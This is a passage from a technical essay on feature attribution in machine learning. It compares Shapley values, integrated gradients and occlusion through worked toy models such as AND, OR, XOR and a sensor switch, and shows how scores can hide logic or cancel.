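Sarpong and Commey identify integrated gradients with the Aumann–Shapley rule, a method for sharing a joint cost that economists knew before machine-learning researchers used the integral. *Axiomatic Attribution for Multilinear Functions* (2011) shows that this rule agrees with the Shapley approach on multilinear functions, even with added terms that each depend on a single feature. In $x_1^2 + x_1 x_2$, both methods credit the square to the first feature and divide the product equally between the two. The paper also shows that attributions for a product of $d$ features take on the order of $d^2$ steps to compute, far fewer than the $2^d$ evaluations of the general Shapley formula.

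The agreement requires both methods to use the same fixed baseline or to average their scores over the same set of baselines. It fails for the conditional value function because that function can give credit to a feature the model ignores, while integrated gradients always gives such a feature zero.

### Fairer, or only different?

With a baseline of (0, 0) and an input of (1, 1), the functions $x_1 x_2$ and $x_1^2 x_2$ have the same value function:

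| | $x_1 x_2$ | $x_1^2 x_2$ |
|---|---|---|
| $v$ with neither feature | 0 | 0 |
| $v$ with the first only | 0 | 0 |
| $v$ with the second only | 0 | 0 |
| $v$ with both | 1 | 1 |
| Shapley values | 1/2, 1/2 | 1/2, 1/2 |
| integrated gradients | 1/2, 1/2 | 2/3, 1/3 |

Shapley values come entirely from the first four rows, so they can't distinguish the two functions. Integrated gradients can.

This is an advantage if values between 0 and 1 are meaningful. But if both features are yes-or-no answers coded as 1 and 0, squaring them changes nothing, so the two functions give the same prediction for every possible case. The scores then differ only because of inputs that can't occur.

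For continuous features, the exponents measure how sensitive the output is to small percentage changes in each feature. Raising the first feature of $x_1^{100} x_2$ by 1% multiplies the output by about 2.7, while raising the second by 1% raises the output by 1%. The 100 to 1 split matches these sensitivities. An equal split is also reasonable, because setting either feature to zero removes the whole output, which makes the two equally necessary.

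The exponent-based split also depends on how the data record a feature. Suppose a model prices the tiling of a square room as side length squared times the price per square metre, with zero baselines. Integrated gradients gives 2/3 of the cost to side length. If the dataset records floor area instead, area gets 1/2, although the price of every room is the same. The Shapley values are 1/2 and 1/2 in both cases because they use only the model's outputs with each feature at either its baseline or its actual value.

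Belahcen and Mussard (2026), in *Aumann-SHAP*, make a stronger case for the unequal split. Their method divides each feature's move from baseline to input into small steps and treats each step as a separate player in a Shapley calculation. A feature's share of an interaction is the sum of its steps' shares. With one step per feature, this is the ordinary Shapley value, which splits the interaction in $x_1 x_2^2$ equally. With two steps per feature, the shares at (1, 1) are 5/12 for $x_1$ and 7/12 for $x_2$. As the steps get smaller, the shares approach 1/3 and 2/3, the same split that integrated gradients gives.

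This helps show how the two methods are related. But Belahcen and Mussard also call the gap between 1/2 and 1/3 "a permanent, irreducible bias" in the equal split. Their test uses the diagonal integral as ground truth, so it shows that their method converges to that integral but can't show that the integral is fairer.

Belahcen and Mussard's results on real data have the same limitation. On German Credit, a dataset of loan applicants, their method and the equal split ranked the changed features differently in 17 of 138 cases. This count measures only how often the two methods disagree, although they call it a measure of faithfulness. In a comparison of two patients from a heart-disease dataset, three features had an interaction of 0.0103, of which the equal split gave cholesterol +0.0034 and their method gave it −0.0044. They call the positive score a sign error, but they judge it only against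 their own path.

One of their tests does use an outside criterion. They copied pixels from an image of a 7 to an image of a 1, in order of score, until the classifier gave the 7 a probability of at least one half. This took 4 pixels with their method, 5 with the equal split, and 14 when they chose pixels by the size of the change. The way of splitting interactions made little difference for this pair of images.

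Belahcen and Mussard also recognize that halfway values may be meaningless for categorical features, so for these they propose averaging the model's outputs at the two ends. This makes the model linear in each such feature, so an interaction between two of them always splits equally. In their main credit example, checking account and credit history receive 0.114 and 0.018 of a shared interaction. This uneven split is possible only if at least one of the two features was on a numerical scale, where the in-between values need a justification.

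### Counting an interaction twice

Integrated gradients and Shapley values divide an interaction into different shares, but with both methods the shares add up to the interaction. This isn't true of two simpler methods, gradient times input and single-feature removal (occlusion). Gradient times input multiplies each feature's value by the slope at the input. Occlusion sets one feature to its baseline and measures how far the output falls.

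For the function $x_1 x_2$ with a zero baseline, the gradient with respect to $x_1$ is $x_2$, so gradient times input gives the first feature the whole product, $x_1 x_2$, and by symmetry gives the second feature the same. Removal gives the same scores, because setting either feature to 0 lowers the output from $x_1 x_2$ to 0. Under both methods, the two scores sum to twice the output.

The two methods divide a product differently when its exponents differ. For $x_1^2 x_2$ at (1, 1), removal gives scores of 1 and 1, while gradient times input gives 2 and 1. Removal scores for a pure interaction sum to its value times the number of features in it. Gradient times input scores for a product of powers sum to its value times $M$, the sum of the exponents. Dividing the gradient times input scores by $M$ gives the integrated gradients scores.

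The double counting is less obvious when the features also have main effects. In the 0, 2, 3, 9 example, removing A lowers the output by 6, and removing B lowers it by 7. These sum to 13, which is the output of 9 plus the interaction of 4 counted a second time. The two alarms have an interaction of −1, which is also counted twice. Each alarm scores 1 − 1 = 0, so the scores sum to 0 although the output is 1.

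Each removal score still correctly measures the effect of removing one feature. The output would fall by 6 without A, but it is a mistake to treat 6 and 7 as parts of a total.

### Fourteen methods in one framework

In *Understanding and Unifying Fourteen Attribution Methods with Taylor Interactions*, Deng, Zou and colleagues (2023) compare many more methods this way. They expand the model in a Taylor series around the baseline and sort the terms by the features they contain. The terms that contain only one feature add up to that feature's main effect. Deng and colleagues prove that the terms containing exactly the features of a larger group add up to the group's Harsanyi dividend, its pure interaction term. They then write each method's scores as weighted sums of these main effects and interaction terms.

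Their example is a classifier that recognizes study rooms by computing $3\,\text{book} + 2\,\text{desk}\cdot\text{lamp}\cdot\text{book}$, where each feature is 1 if the object is present. With all three objects present, the output is 5. The Shapley value gives the book its main effect, 3, plus a third of the interaction's 2, or about 3.67 in total. Removal gives the book 3 + 2 = 5 and the desk and the lamp 2 each, so the scores sum to 9.

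Deng and colleagues propose three principles for a faithful attribution:

- Low approximation error: the scores should cover nearly all of the Taylor series.
- No unrelated allocation: an effect should go only to the features that produce it.
- Complete allocation: the shares of each effect should add up to that effect.

Six of the fourteen methods meet all three:

| Methods | What each member of an interaction receives | Principles not met |
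|---|---|---|
| Shapley value, Deep SHAP | an equal share | – |
| integrated gradients, expected gradients, DeepLIFT Rescale | a share proportional to its exponent | – |
| DeepLIFT RevealCancel | an exponent-based share within its group of positive or negative contributors; interactions across the groups go half to each | – |
| single-feature removal, prediction difference | the whole interaction | complete allocation |
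| patch removal | the whole interaction, as do unrelated pixels in the same patch | complete allocation, no unrelated allocation |
| LRP-αβ, Deep Taylor | an exponent-based share, weighted by sign; some credit also goes to features outside the interaction | no unrelated allocation |
| gradient times input, LRP-ε, Grad-CAM | nothing, as only first-order terms count | low approximation error |

Expected gradients averages integrated gradients over several baselines, and prediction difference averages the effect of removing a feature in the same way. Grad-CAM scores locations in a late layer of an image network. Deep SHAP, Deep Taylor and the DeepLIFT and LRP methods pass scores backward from the output, one layer at a time. Most of the theorems about these backward methods cover only a single layer, so satisfying the principles there doesn't show how a method divides a deep network's interactions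 among the input features.

The last row seems to contradict the double counting in $x_1 x_2$ because Deng and colleagues classify gradient times input by expanding the function around the input instead of the baseline. Around the baseline (0, 0), the first-order terms of $x_1 x_2$ are zero, yet the method gives each feature the whole product. With this expansion point, which the other methods use, gradient times input covers the interaction but allocates too much of it, so it fails complete allocation.

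Deng and colleagues checked their formulas by comparing predicted and actual scores for seven of the methods, on models trained to recognize handwritten digits. The errors were at most 0.16% for second-order polynomials and 2.69% for small sigmoid networks. But the baselines were slightly perturbed copies of the inputs, and the predictions used only first- and second-order terms. In a second-order interaction term, two features each have an exponent of 1, so the exponent rule and the equal split divide the term identically. The experiment therefore couldn't test the difference between the two rules, and the support for that difference comes from the proofs.

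Deng and colleagues also found that methods meeting all three principles were usually better at predicting how the output changes when part of an image is removed, and slightly better on average at locating objects in photographs. Deng and colleagues don't claim that such methods are ideal, and the principles don't determine which of them is best. For $x_1^2 x_2 x_3^2$, shares of 2/5, 1/5 and 2/5 satisfy the principles just as well as three equal shares.

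For images, they suggest that the equal split may be more suitable, because integrated gradients tends to give more credit to pixels with larger values. The shares set by the exponent rule don't depend on pixel values, but the size of each term does. For example, $x_1^2 x_2 + x_1 x_2^2$ is symmetric in the two pixels. With a black baseline of (0, 0), the first term is 4 at (2, 1), and two thirds of it goes to the first pixel. The second term is 2, and two thirds of it goes to the second pixel. The brighter pixel therefore scores 3.33 and the darker one 2.67, whereas both Shapley values are 3.

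## Small models with different logic and identical scores

Two models can use the same features in opposite ways and still have the same attribution scores. The simplest cases have two binary features, both 1 in the input and 0 in the baseline. One model outputs 1 only if both features are 1 (AND), another outputs 1 if at least one feature is 1 (OR), and a third outputs the average of the two features.

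| | AND | OR | average |
|---|---|---|---|
| $v$ with neither feature | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| $v$ with one feature, the other removed | 0 | 1 | 1/2 |
| $v$ with both | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| pure interaction term | 1 | −1 | 0 |
| Shapley values | 1/2, 1/2 | 1/2, 1/2 | 1/2, 1/2 |

Removing one feature lowers the output of AND to 0 and the average to 1/2, and leaves OR at 1, but the scores are the same in all three columns. Integrated gradients also gives each feature 1/2 if the models are written as $x_1x_2$, $x_1 + x_2 - x_1x_2$ and $(x_1+x_2)/2$, since each is linear in each feature separately.

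If a model treats two features alike, symmetry makes their scores equal and completeness makes them sum to 1, so each score is 1/2 whatever the model does with one feature alone. In *On the Extension of Pseudo-Boolean Functions for the Aggregation of Interacting Criteria*, Grabisch, Labreuche and Vansnick (2008) consider the same cases in decision-making, where $v$ measures how attractive an option is when it satisfies only some of the criteria. If satisfying either criterion alone is worth $t$ and satisfying both is worth 1, each criterion's Shapley value is 1/2 for every $t$ between 0 and 1. The interaction term is $1 - 2t$, which falls from 1 for AND ($t = 0$) to −1 for OR ($t = 1$). Grabisch et al. call the criteria complementary when this term is positive and substitutive when it is negative. As Grabisch and Labreuche (2007) explain in *Derivative of functions over lattices*, fully complementary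 criteria have no value alone but become important together.

The formula in *CHOQOLATE* (2026) combines both kinds of logic for graded inputs between 0 and 1. With two inputs it is

$$C(u_1, u_2) = a_1u_1 + a_2u_2 + b\,\min(u_1, u_2) + c\,\max(u_1, u_2)$$

where the minimum acts as a soft AND and the maximum as a soft OR. The Shapley value of the first input is $a_1 + (b+c)/2$, so moving all the weight from the minimum to the maximum doesn't change it. The outputs can change a lot. At inputs of 0.9 and 0.1, the minimum alone gives 0.1 and the maximum alone gives 0.9. Anyone with access to the formula can still read $b$ and $c$ separately, but someone who has only the Shapley values can't.

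### A sum and a product

Kumar, Scheidegger and colleagues (2021), in *Shapley Residuals*, give a pair of models with three features:

$$f_1 = x_1 + x_2 + x_3 \qquad\qquad f_2 = x_1 + 2x_2x_3$$

The features are independent and average zero, and the input is (1, 1, 1). Both models output 3 at this input and 0 on average. In $f_2$, knowing only $x_2$ or only $x_3$ leaves the expected output at 0, because the other averages zero. Knowing both raises it to 2. So $f_2$ has a main effect of 1 for $x_1$ and an interaction of 2 between $x_2$ and $x_3$, which the Shapley value splits equally between them. Each feature gets a score of 1, as in $f_1$. The scores are also 1 in $3x_1x_2x_3$, where the whole output is a single interaction among all three features.

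The three models respond differently to changes in the input:

| Change at (1, 1, 1) | $x_1+x_2+x_3$ | $x_1+2x_2x_3$ | $3x_1x_2x_3$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| raise $x_1$ by 1 | +1 | +1 | +3 |
| raise $x_2$ by 1 | +1 | +2 | +3 |
| raise $x_2$ and $x_3$ by 1 each | +2 | +6 | +9 |
| set $x_2$ to its average of 0 | −1 | −2 | −3 |

In $f_2$, the marginal contribution of $x_2$ is 0 when $x_3$ is absent and 2 when it is present, and the score of 1 is the average. A feature's Shapley residual is the part of its marginal contributions that no additive game can reproduce. It is zero for every feature in $f_1$, but only for $x_1$ in $f_2$. Kumar, Scheidegger and their co-authors propose treating a nonzero residual as a warning that changing $x_2$ or $x_3$ may not affect the output the way changing $x_1$ does.

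Sivill and Flach (2023) also use $f_2$ in *Shapley Sets*. They accept that equal scores make sense as a measure of how much each feature contributed to the change in prediction, but they object that the scores don't reflect the model's behavior, since changing $x_2$ or $x_3$ has twice the impact of changing $x_1$. That ratio depends on the input. If $x_3$ were 0.5, raising $x_2$ by 1 would add 1, the same as raising $x_1$ by that amount.

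### Shares, sensitivity and necessity

The main reply to these examples, which Sivill and Flach concede, is that the scores for AND, OR and the average are correct as shares of the difference between the output and the reference value. The error is to read a share as a sensitivity (the change in output when the feature changes), as a sign that the output requires the feature, or as a description of the model's rule.

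Suppose a bank's model flags card payments using two features, whether the payment is large and whether it comes from abroad. A customer whose large foreign payment was flagged asks whether a smaller foreign payment would have gone through. If the model is AND, it would have. If the model is OR, the bank would still have flagged it. If the model averages the features and the bank flags everything above some threshold, the smaller payment would have been flagged only if the threshold is below 1/2. Both features score 1/2 in all three cases, so the customer can't tell from the scores whether a smaller payment would have gone through.

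Running the model on the smaller payment would answer the question. More generally, Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022) argue in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* that once users have defined the task concretely, evaluating the model repeatedly can work better than many complex attribution methods.

So the reply is right, but the claim it supports is rather modest. For AND and OR, a share of 1/2 shows only that the two features play the same role in the model.

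A feature's share of the output can also differ from the output's sensitivity to that feature when there is no interaction. In their 2020 paper, Kumar and colleagues use a model with one feature, $f(x) = 2 - (x-1)^2$, where $x$ has a mean of 0 and a variance of 1. The average output is 0, and a person with $x = 1$ gets an output of 2, so the feature scores 2. This output is the maximum, so any change in $x$ lowers it, although the person might conclude from the score that a higher $x$ would raise it.

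*Towards Unifying Feature Attribution and Counterfactual Explanations* (2020) measures necessity and sufficiency separately. A feature's value is necessary for a prediction if changing only that feature changes the prediction, and sufficient if the prediction stays the same when that feature is held fixed and all the others vary. At (1, 1), each feature of AND is necessary but not sufficient, while each feature of OR is sufficient but not necessary.

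The Shapley value mixes necessity and sufficiency. *Local Explanations via Necessity and Sufficiency* (2021) treats $v(S)$ as a measure of how sufficient the features in $S$ are for the prediction, so a feature's Shapley value is the average amount it adds to the sufficiency of a random set. In OR, a feature adds 1 to the empty set and 0 to the set containing the other feature, while in AND it adds 0 and then 1, so the average is 1/2 in both models.

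Within a single model, the scores can partly indicate which features are necessary. In a toy example, *On the Connection between Game-Theoretic Feature Attributions and Counterfactual Explanations* (2023) compares an input with a counterfactual, an altered version that gets a different prediction. Features that must change to get the new prediction have the largest Shapley scores, features that are only part of a sufficient set have smaller ones, and irrelevant features have zero. The beetle from Lipton's argument fits this pattern. The temperature, which long wings require, scores 2/3, and each mutation scores 1/6.

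But a reader who sees only the scores 2/3, 1/6 and 1/6 can't infer that the first feature is necessary. The beetle's rule is $x_1$ AND ($x_2$ OR $x_3$). The rule $x_1$ OR ($x_2$ AND $x_3$) gives the same scores at (1, 1, 1), although $x_1$ is sufficient in this rule and not necessary. This second rule has a main effect of 1 for $x_1$, an interaction of 1 between $x_2$ and $x_3$, and an interaction of −1 among all three. So $x_1$ gets 1 − 1/3 = 2/3, and $x_2$ and $x_3$ get 1/2 − 1/3 = 1/6 each.

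This isn't a coincidence. For any value function one can define a partner,

$$v^*(S) = v(N) - v(N \setminus S)$$

which is the fall in output when the features in $S$ go back to their baselines. Removing features in some order produces the same steps as adding them in the reverse order, with the direction of each step reversed. The Shapley value averages over all orders, so $v$ and $v^*$ always have the same Shapley values. The partner of AND is OR, since removing either feature from AND loses the whole output, and the partner of the beetle's rule is $x_1$ OR ($x_2$ AND $x_3$). More generally, taking the partner of a yes-or-no rule turns every feature that the output requires into one that is enough by itself, without changing any score.

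### Exclusive-or

The exclusive-or function (XOR) outputs 1 if exactly one of two features is 1. As a formula, it is $x_1(1-x_2) + x_2(1-x_1)$. If the four possible inputs are equally common, the average output is 1/2, and knowing one feature leaves it at 1/2, because the other feature is equally likely to match it or differ from it. The value functions at two of the inputs are:

| | Input (1, 1) | Input (1, 0) |
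|---|---|---|
| $v$ with neither feature | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| $v$ with the first only | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| $v$ with the second only | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| $v$ with both | 0 | 1 |
| pure interaction term | −0.5 | 0.5 |
| Shapley values | −0.25, −0.25 | 0.25, 0.25 |

Input (0, 0) works like (1, 1), and (0, 1) works like (1, 0). Neither feature has a main effect at any input, so every score is half of the interaction between them. The value $x_1 = 1$ lowers the output when $x_2$ is 1 and raises it when $x_2$ is 0.

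The Shapley value at least detects that both features matter. *Explaining the data or explaining a model?* (2020) notes that XOR's output is statistically independent of each feature, so methods that examine one feature at a time find nothing. The paper also reports that the built-in importance measure of XGBoost, a popular program for fitting tree ensembles, gave one feature 1 and the other 0, while Shapley-based measures gave them equal scores. In a decision tree for XOR, all the improvement in prediction comes from the second split, which may be why XGBoost credited only one feature.

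With a baseline of (0, 0), XOR's prediction at (1, 0) gets a score of 1 for the first feature and 0 for the second, because the second feature matches its baseline. OR gets the same scores, and so does a model that returns $x_1$ and ignores $x_2$. Changing the second feature to 1 leaves the output of these two models at 1 but changes XOR's output to 0. With a baseline of (1, 1), the same XOR prediction gets scores of 0 and 1, because only the second feature differs from its baseline.

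Bilodeau and colleagues cite a study that used Shapley values to judge which eligibility criteria clinical trials could drop. The researchers took values close to zero to mean that a criterion had no effect on the hazard ratio for patients' survival. Bilodeau and colleagues warn that a zero score doesn't generally mean the output is insensitive to a feature. XOR at (1, 0) is about the smallest example of this.

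### The tables in SHAP's documentation

SHAP's own documentation fits small decision trees to AND, OR and XOR, using 100 rows of data with 25 of each combination of the two features. It gives scores for (1, 1) and (0, 0) and leaves the mixed inputs for readers to run. The same calculation gives the mixed rows and the scores for the average:

| Input | AND | OR | average | XOR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
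| (1, 1) | 0.375, 0.375 | 0.125, 0.125 | 0.25, 0.25 | −0.25, −0.25 |
| (1, 0) | 0.125, −0.375 | 0.375, −0.125 | 0.25, −0.25 | 0.25, 0.25 |
| (0, 1) | −0.375, 0.125 | −0.125, 0.375 | −0.25, 0.25 | 0.25, 0.25 |
| (0, 0) | −0.125, −0.125 | −0.375, −0.375 | −0.25, −0.25 | −0.25, −0.25 |
| reference value | 0.25 | 0.75 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

At (0, 0), both features have negative scores under AND and under XOR. Someone who wanted a higher output might try changing one of them to 1. This would leave AND at 0 but raise XOR from 0 to 1. Changing both would raise AND to 1 and leave XOR at 0.

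All four scores in the documentation's XOR table are −0.25, so a reader could think that these features always lower the output. Positive scores appear only at the mixed inputs, which the table leaves out. In the AND table, the scores change from negative at (0, 0) to positive at (1, 1), much as they would in a model that simply added the features.

Averaging over data still gives some models with different logic the same scores. AND and OR now have different scores at (1, 1) because their reference values differ, leaving AND 0.75 to split equally between its features and OR 0.25. But the model $-0.5 + 0.75x_1 + 0.75x_2$ has the same reference value as AND and the same scores at (1, 1), even though changing one feature to 0 lowers its output to 0.25 and AND's to 0. XOR and the average of the two features also have the same scores, reference values and outputs at (0, 0), but changing one feature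 to 1 raises the average to 0.5 and XOR to 1.

### Scores from many inputs

Comparing scores across several inputs can reveal interactions that don't show in the scores for a single input. In the column for the average, $x_1 = 1$ always scores 0.25. Under AND it scores 0.375 when $x_2$ is 1 and 0.125 when $x_2$ is 0. Under OR these two scores are swapped, and under XOR the score changes sign with $x_2$. A change in a feature's score while its value stays the same is therefore a sign of interaction, and the pattern of change gives some idea of the kind.

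For any model, if the scores are exact and use the interventional value function, the model has no interactions exactly when each feature's score depends only on that feature's value. If the model is a sum of separate functions $g_i(x_i)$, feature $i$ scores $g_i(x_i) - \mathbb{E}[g_i(X_i)]$, which depends only on $x_i$. Conversely, if every feature's score depends only on its own value at all possible inputs, then by completeness the prediction is a constant plus a sum of single-feature functions.

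One extra input is enough to distinguish $x_1 + x_2 + x_3$ from $x_1 + 2x_2x_3$. At (1, 1, 2), the first model has scores of 1, 1 and 2, while the second has scores of 1, 2 and 2. The outputs, 4 and 5, already distinguish the models, but the scores also help locate the interaction. In the second model, the score of $x_2$ has risen from 1 to 2 although $x_2$ hasn't changed, and the score of $x_1$ is still 1.

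The conditional value function makes this comparison less reliable. For two normally distributed features with means of 0, variances of 1 and a correlation of $\alpha$, the formula in *Shapley Residuals* gives the first feature of $x_1 + 3x_2$ a score of

$$x_1 + \frac{\alpha\,(3x_1 - x_2)}{2}$$

The score for $x_1$ depends on $x_2$ even though the model is additive. With $\alpha = 0.5$ and $x_1 = 1$, the score is 1.75 when $x_2 = 0$ and 1.25 when $x_2 = 2$. This difference is not evidence of an interaction in the model.

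Real datasets also contain only some of the possible inputs. If the two features of AND were always equal in the data, $x_1 = 1$ would occur only with $x_2 = 1$ and would always get the same score. To find the interaction, someone would have to run the model on inputs where the two features differ.

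## How effects of opposite sign cancel within one score

A Shapley value averages a feature's marginal contributions over all the orders in which features can be added. If the feature raises the output in some orders and lowers it in others, the average can be close to zero even though the feature changes the output every time it is added. In a two-feature model, the first feature's value is its main effect plus half of the interaction, $m_1 + m_{12}/2$, which is zero when the interaction is minus twice the main effect. With three features, two interactions can also cancel each other. For the model $x_1x_2 - x_1x_3$, with a baseline of zeros and the input (1, 1, 1), the first feature gets +1/2 from its interaction with the second feature and −1/2 from its interaction with the third, so its Shapley value is zero.

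In *Shapley Residuals*, Kumar and colleagues give an example in which a main effect offsets an interaction. An algorithm makes admissions decisions from gender and department alone, using

$$f(g, d) = g + d - 2gd$$

Here $g$ is −1 for men and 1 for everyone else, $d$ is 1 or −1 for the two departments, and applicants get in if $f$ is above 0. Suppose both features average zero and are uncorrelated, so that $f$ also averages zero. For an applicant with $g = 1$ and $d = 1$, knowing either feature alone raises the expected output from 0 to 1, and knowing both brings it back to 0. Gender therefore contributes +1 if it is added first and −1 if it is added after department. The same holds for department with the order reversed, so both features score 0.

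But gender decides this case, because a man applying to the same department would have an output of 2. The scores for all four kinds of applicant are:

| $g$ | $d$ | $f$ | decision | gender's score | department's score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0 | reject | 0 | 0 |
| −1 | 1 | 2 | admit | 0 | 2 |
| 1 | −1 | 2 | admit | 2 | 0 |
| −1 | −1 | −4 | reject | −2 | −2 |

Gender scores 0 for everyone in department 1, although the department admits men and rejects everyone else. The scores compare each applicant with people in both departments, where gender has opposite effects that cancel. If the averages use only applicants to department 1, the model reduces to $1 - g$, and gender scores +1 for men and −1 for everyone else. An auditor who suspects one department would do better to compare its applicants only with each other.

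The zeros at (1, 1) are still correct as shares of the difference between the output and its average, because that difference is zero and the formula treats the two features alike. But they apply only to the number $f$. The decision is the XOR of the two features, and explaining it directly gives each feature −0.25 at this input.

Effects can partly cancel even when the coefficients don't have the exact values needed for a score of zero. With $g + d - 1.8gd$, gender scores 0.1 at (1, 1), although changing gender moves the output from 0.2 to 1.8.

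### A switch between two features

An if-then rule can produce both kinds of cancellation. Suppose a model returns $x_2$ if $x_1 = 1$ and $x_3$ otherwise, like a monitor that reads one of two sensors depending on a switch:

$$f = x_1x_2 + (1 - x_1)x_3$$

Take a baseline of (0, 0, 1) and an input of (1, 1, 0). The output is 1 at both, first because $x_3$ is 1 and then because $x_2$ is. The model has four non-zero terms between these points, and the Shapley value divides them as follows:

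| Term | Amount | to $x_1$ | to $x_2$ | to $x_3$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| main effect of $x_1$ | −1 | −1 | – | – |
| main effect of $x_3$ | −1 | – | – | −1 |
| interaction of $x_1$ and $x_2$ | 1 | 1/2 | 1/2 | – |
| interaction of $x_1$ and $x_3$ | 1 | 1/2 | – | 1/2 |
| score | 0 | 0 | 1/2 | −1/2 |

The switch scores 0, although setting it back to 0 would change the output from 1 to 0. $x_3$ scores −1/2, although changing it alone would not affect the output at this input. Lowering $x_3$ reduces the output by 1 when the switch is at 0, and an interaction of +1 cancels that effect when the switch is at 1. This interaction is split equally between $x_3$ and the switch, so half of $x_3$'s main effect remains in its score.

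Integrated gradients gives the same three scores because the formula is linear in each feature separately. On the straight path from baseline to input, the features are at $(\alpha, \alpha, 1-\alpha)$, and the slope for the switch is the difference between the two sensors:

$$\frac{\partial f}{\partial x_1} = x_2 - x_3 = 2\alpha - 1$$

The slope is negative over the first half of the path and positive over the second. The two halves contribute −1/4 and +1/4. Keeping these contributions separate would show that the switch matters, but it would require a second number per feature.

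The Shapley value reaches the same total as integrated gradients but cancels larger amounts to get there. The switch contributes −1 when it enters first, 0 when it enters second and +1 when it enters last. Each position has a weight of 1/3, so the weighted contributions of −1/3 and +1/3 sum to zero. Integrated gradients cancels smaller amounts because the slope at each point already combines the positive and negative effects.

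A slope can change sign along the path without any interaction. The one-feature model $2 - (x-1)^2$ from the previous section outputs 1 at both $x = 0$ and $x = 2$. Its slope is positive up to $x = 1$ and negative after that, and the feature scores 0.

Averaging over data changes the scores. If all eight possible inputs are equally common, the scores at (1, 1, 0) are 0.25, 0.375 and −0.125. The switch now has a positive score, while the unused sensor still has a negative one. For any input, the switch's score is

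$$\phi_1 = \tfrac12\,\big(x_1 - \tfrac12\big)(x_2 - x_3)$$

so it drops to 0 whenever the two sensors agree. At (1, 1, 1), for example, its interaction with $x_2$ is +1/4 and its interaction with $x_3$ is −1/4. In this version of the example, the switch scores 0 at exactly those inputs where flipping it alone leaves the output unchanged.

### One prediction or many

Averaging scores over a dataset can also make them cancel. If the four kinds of applicant are equally common, gender's scores of 0, 0, 2 and −2 average to 0. Charts of overall feature importance usually avoid this by averaging the absolute scores, which gives gender an importance of 1.

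Taking absolute values does not undo cancellation within one prediction, because the effects cancel when the score is computed. The applicant at (1, 1) still has a score of 0 for gender. If the chart covers only department 1 but the value function averages over both departments, gender's mean absolute score is also 0.

Over all possible inputs, such cancellation can't hide a feature completely, at least when the features are independent and the value function averages over them. The pure interaction terms are then uncorrelated with each other, so the variance of a feature's score is

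$$\mathrm{Var}(\phi_i) = \sum_{T \ni i} \frac{\mathrm{Var}(m(T))}{|T|^2}$$

This is zero only if all of the feature's terms are zero. For gender, the main effect has variance 1 and the interaction has variance 4, so the formula gives 1 + 4/4 = 2, which matches the four scores in the table.

Cancellation can still distort the ranking. In the switch example with uniform averages, flipping any one of the three features changes the output at four of the eight inputs, but the mean absolute scores are 1/8 for the switch and 1/4 for each sensor. The switch scores 0 at the four inputs where its interactions cancel. An unused sensor still scores 1/8 in absolute value, because its interaction cancels only part of its main effect.

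### Irrelevant features with high scores

Huang and Marques-Silva (2023), in *The Inadequacy of Shapley Values for Explainability*, judge Shapley values against a logical definition of feature relevance. An abductive explanation is a set of features whose actual values guarantee the prediction, whatever values the other features take, and dropping any feature from the set breaks that guarantee. A feature is relevant if it belongs to at least one abductive explanation, and irrelevant otherwise. The paper uses the conditional value function and treats all possible inputs as equally likely.

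One of their examples is the switch. At (1, 1, 1), the switch and $x_2$ are enough to guarantee an output of 1, and so are the two sensors, $x_2$ and $x_3$. All three features are therefore relevant, but the switch scores 0. At (1, 0, 1) the output is 0, and the only abductive explanation consists of the switch and $x_2$, so $x_3$ is irrelevant, but it scores 1/8.

An irrelevant feature can even get the largest score. *A Refutation of Shapley Values for Explainability* (Huang and Marques-Silva, 2023) uses a model with four yes-or-no features that outputs 1 only if $x_4 = 1$ and exactly one of the other three is 0. At (1, 1, 1, 1) the output is 0. Changing any one of the first three features to 0 makes the output 1, whereas changing only $x_4$ leaves it at 0. The only abductive explanation consists of the first three features. Yet each of them scores −0.12, while $x_4$ scores 0.17.

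The value function depends only on whether $x_4$ is known and on how many of the other three are:

| Known among the first three | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $v$ without $x_4$ | 3/16 | 1/4 | 1/4 | 0 |
| $v$ with $x_4$ | 3/8 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 0 |
| contribution of $x_4$ | 3/16 | 1/4 | 1/4 | 0 |

In a random order, $x_4$ is equally likely to enter after zero, one, two or three of the others, so its score is the average of the bottom row, 11/64 or about 0.17. None of its contributions is negative, so nothing cancels. The score comes from the value function, which includes inputs where one of the first three features is 0 and $x_4$ does matter.

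The other three features lose credit to cancellation. The first of them to enter raises $v$, for example from 3/16 to 1/4, and the last one lowers it to 0. If we average the absolute values of the contributions instead, each of these features gets 11/64, the same as $x_4$. Cancellation in their scores therefore explains why $x_4$ ranks ahead of them, while its own credit comes from the value function.

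### Which cause is more common

For any yes-or-no model with this value function, a relevant feature can score 0 only if its contributions cancel. Suppose the output is 1. A relevant feature completes at least one set that guarantees the output, so adding it to the rest of that set raises $v$ from below 1 to exactly 1. This contribution is positive, so the feature can score 0 only if negative contributions offset it. The same argument works with the signs reversed if the output is 0. An irrelevant feature, however, can have a non-zero score without any cancellation.

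Huang and Marques-Silva checked all 65,536 yes-or-no functions of four features at all 16 inputs, which makes 1,048,576 combinations of a function and an input:

| Problem | Number of cases | Functions with at least one case |
|---|---|---|
| an irrelevant feature has a non-zero score | 781,696 | 99.67% |
| an irrelevant feature ranks above a relevant one | 105,184 | 61.72% |
| a relevant feature scores 0 | 43,008 | 11.90% |
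| the first and third problems together | 5,728 | 3.96% |

Unearned credit from the value function is about 18 times as common as complete cancellation. The percentages of functions look worse than the case counts because a function is counted if even one of its 16 inputs shows the problem. Wrong rankings, for example, occur in 61.72% of the functions but in at most about 10% of the combinations of function and input. Most of these functions are arbitrary tables of zeros and ones that nobody would train a model to compute.

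They also fitted decision trees to six public datasets with yes-or-no features. An irrelevant feature outranked a relevant one at 3.1% to 59.4% of inputs, depending on the dataset, and at more than half of inputs for three of them. For the dataset xd6, irrelevant features made up most of the top three at 25.8% of inputs. No relevant feature scored exactly 0 in these trees. All of these figures come from exact Shapley values, so they aren't due to sampling error.

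*A Refutation* shows that such cases don't depend on having few features. Its construction for complete cancellation generalizes the switch. It takes any yes-or-no function and a copy that uses a separate group of features, then adds a switch that selects which of the two to return. At an input where the original and the copy have the same feature values, let $a$ be the expected output of the unselected function given the features known so far, and $b$ that of the selected one. Learning the switch changes the expected output from $(a+b)/2$ to $b$, a contribution of $(b-a)/2$. Exchanging the known features between the two groups reverses the sign without changing the number of known features, so every contribution has an opposite with the same weight, and the switch scores 0 for any choice of function.

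### Models with numerical outputs

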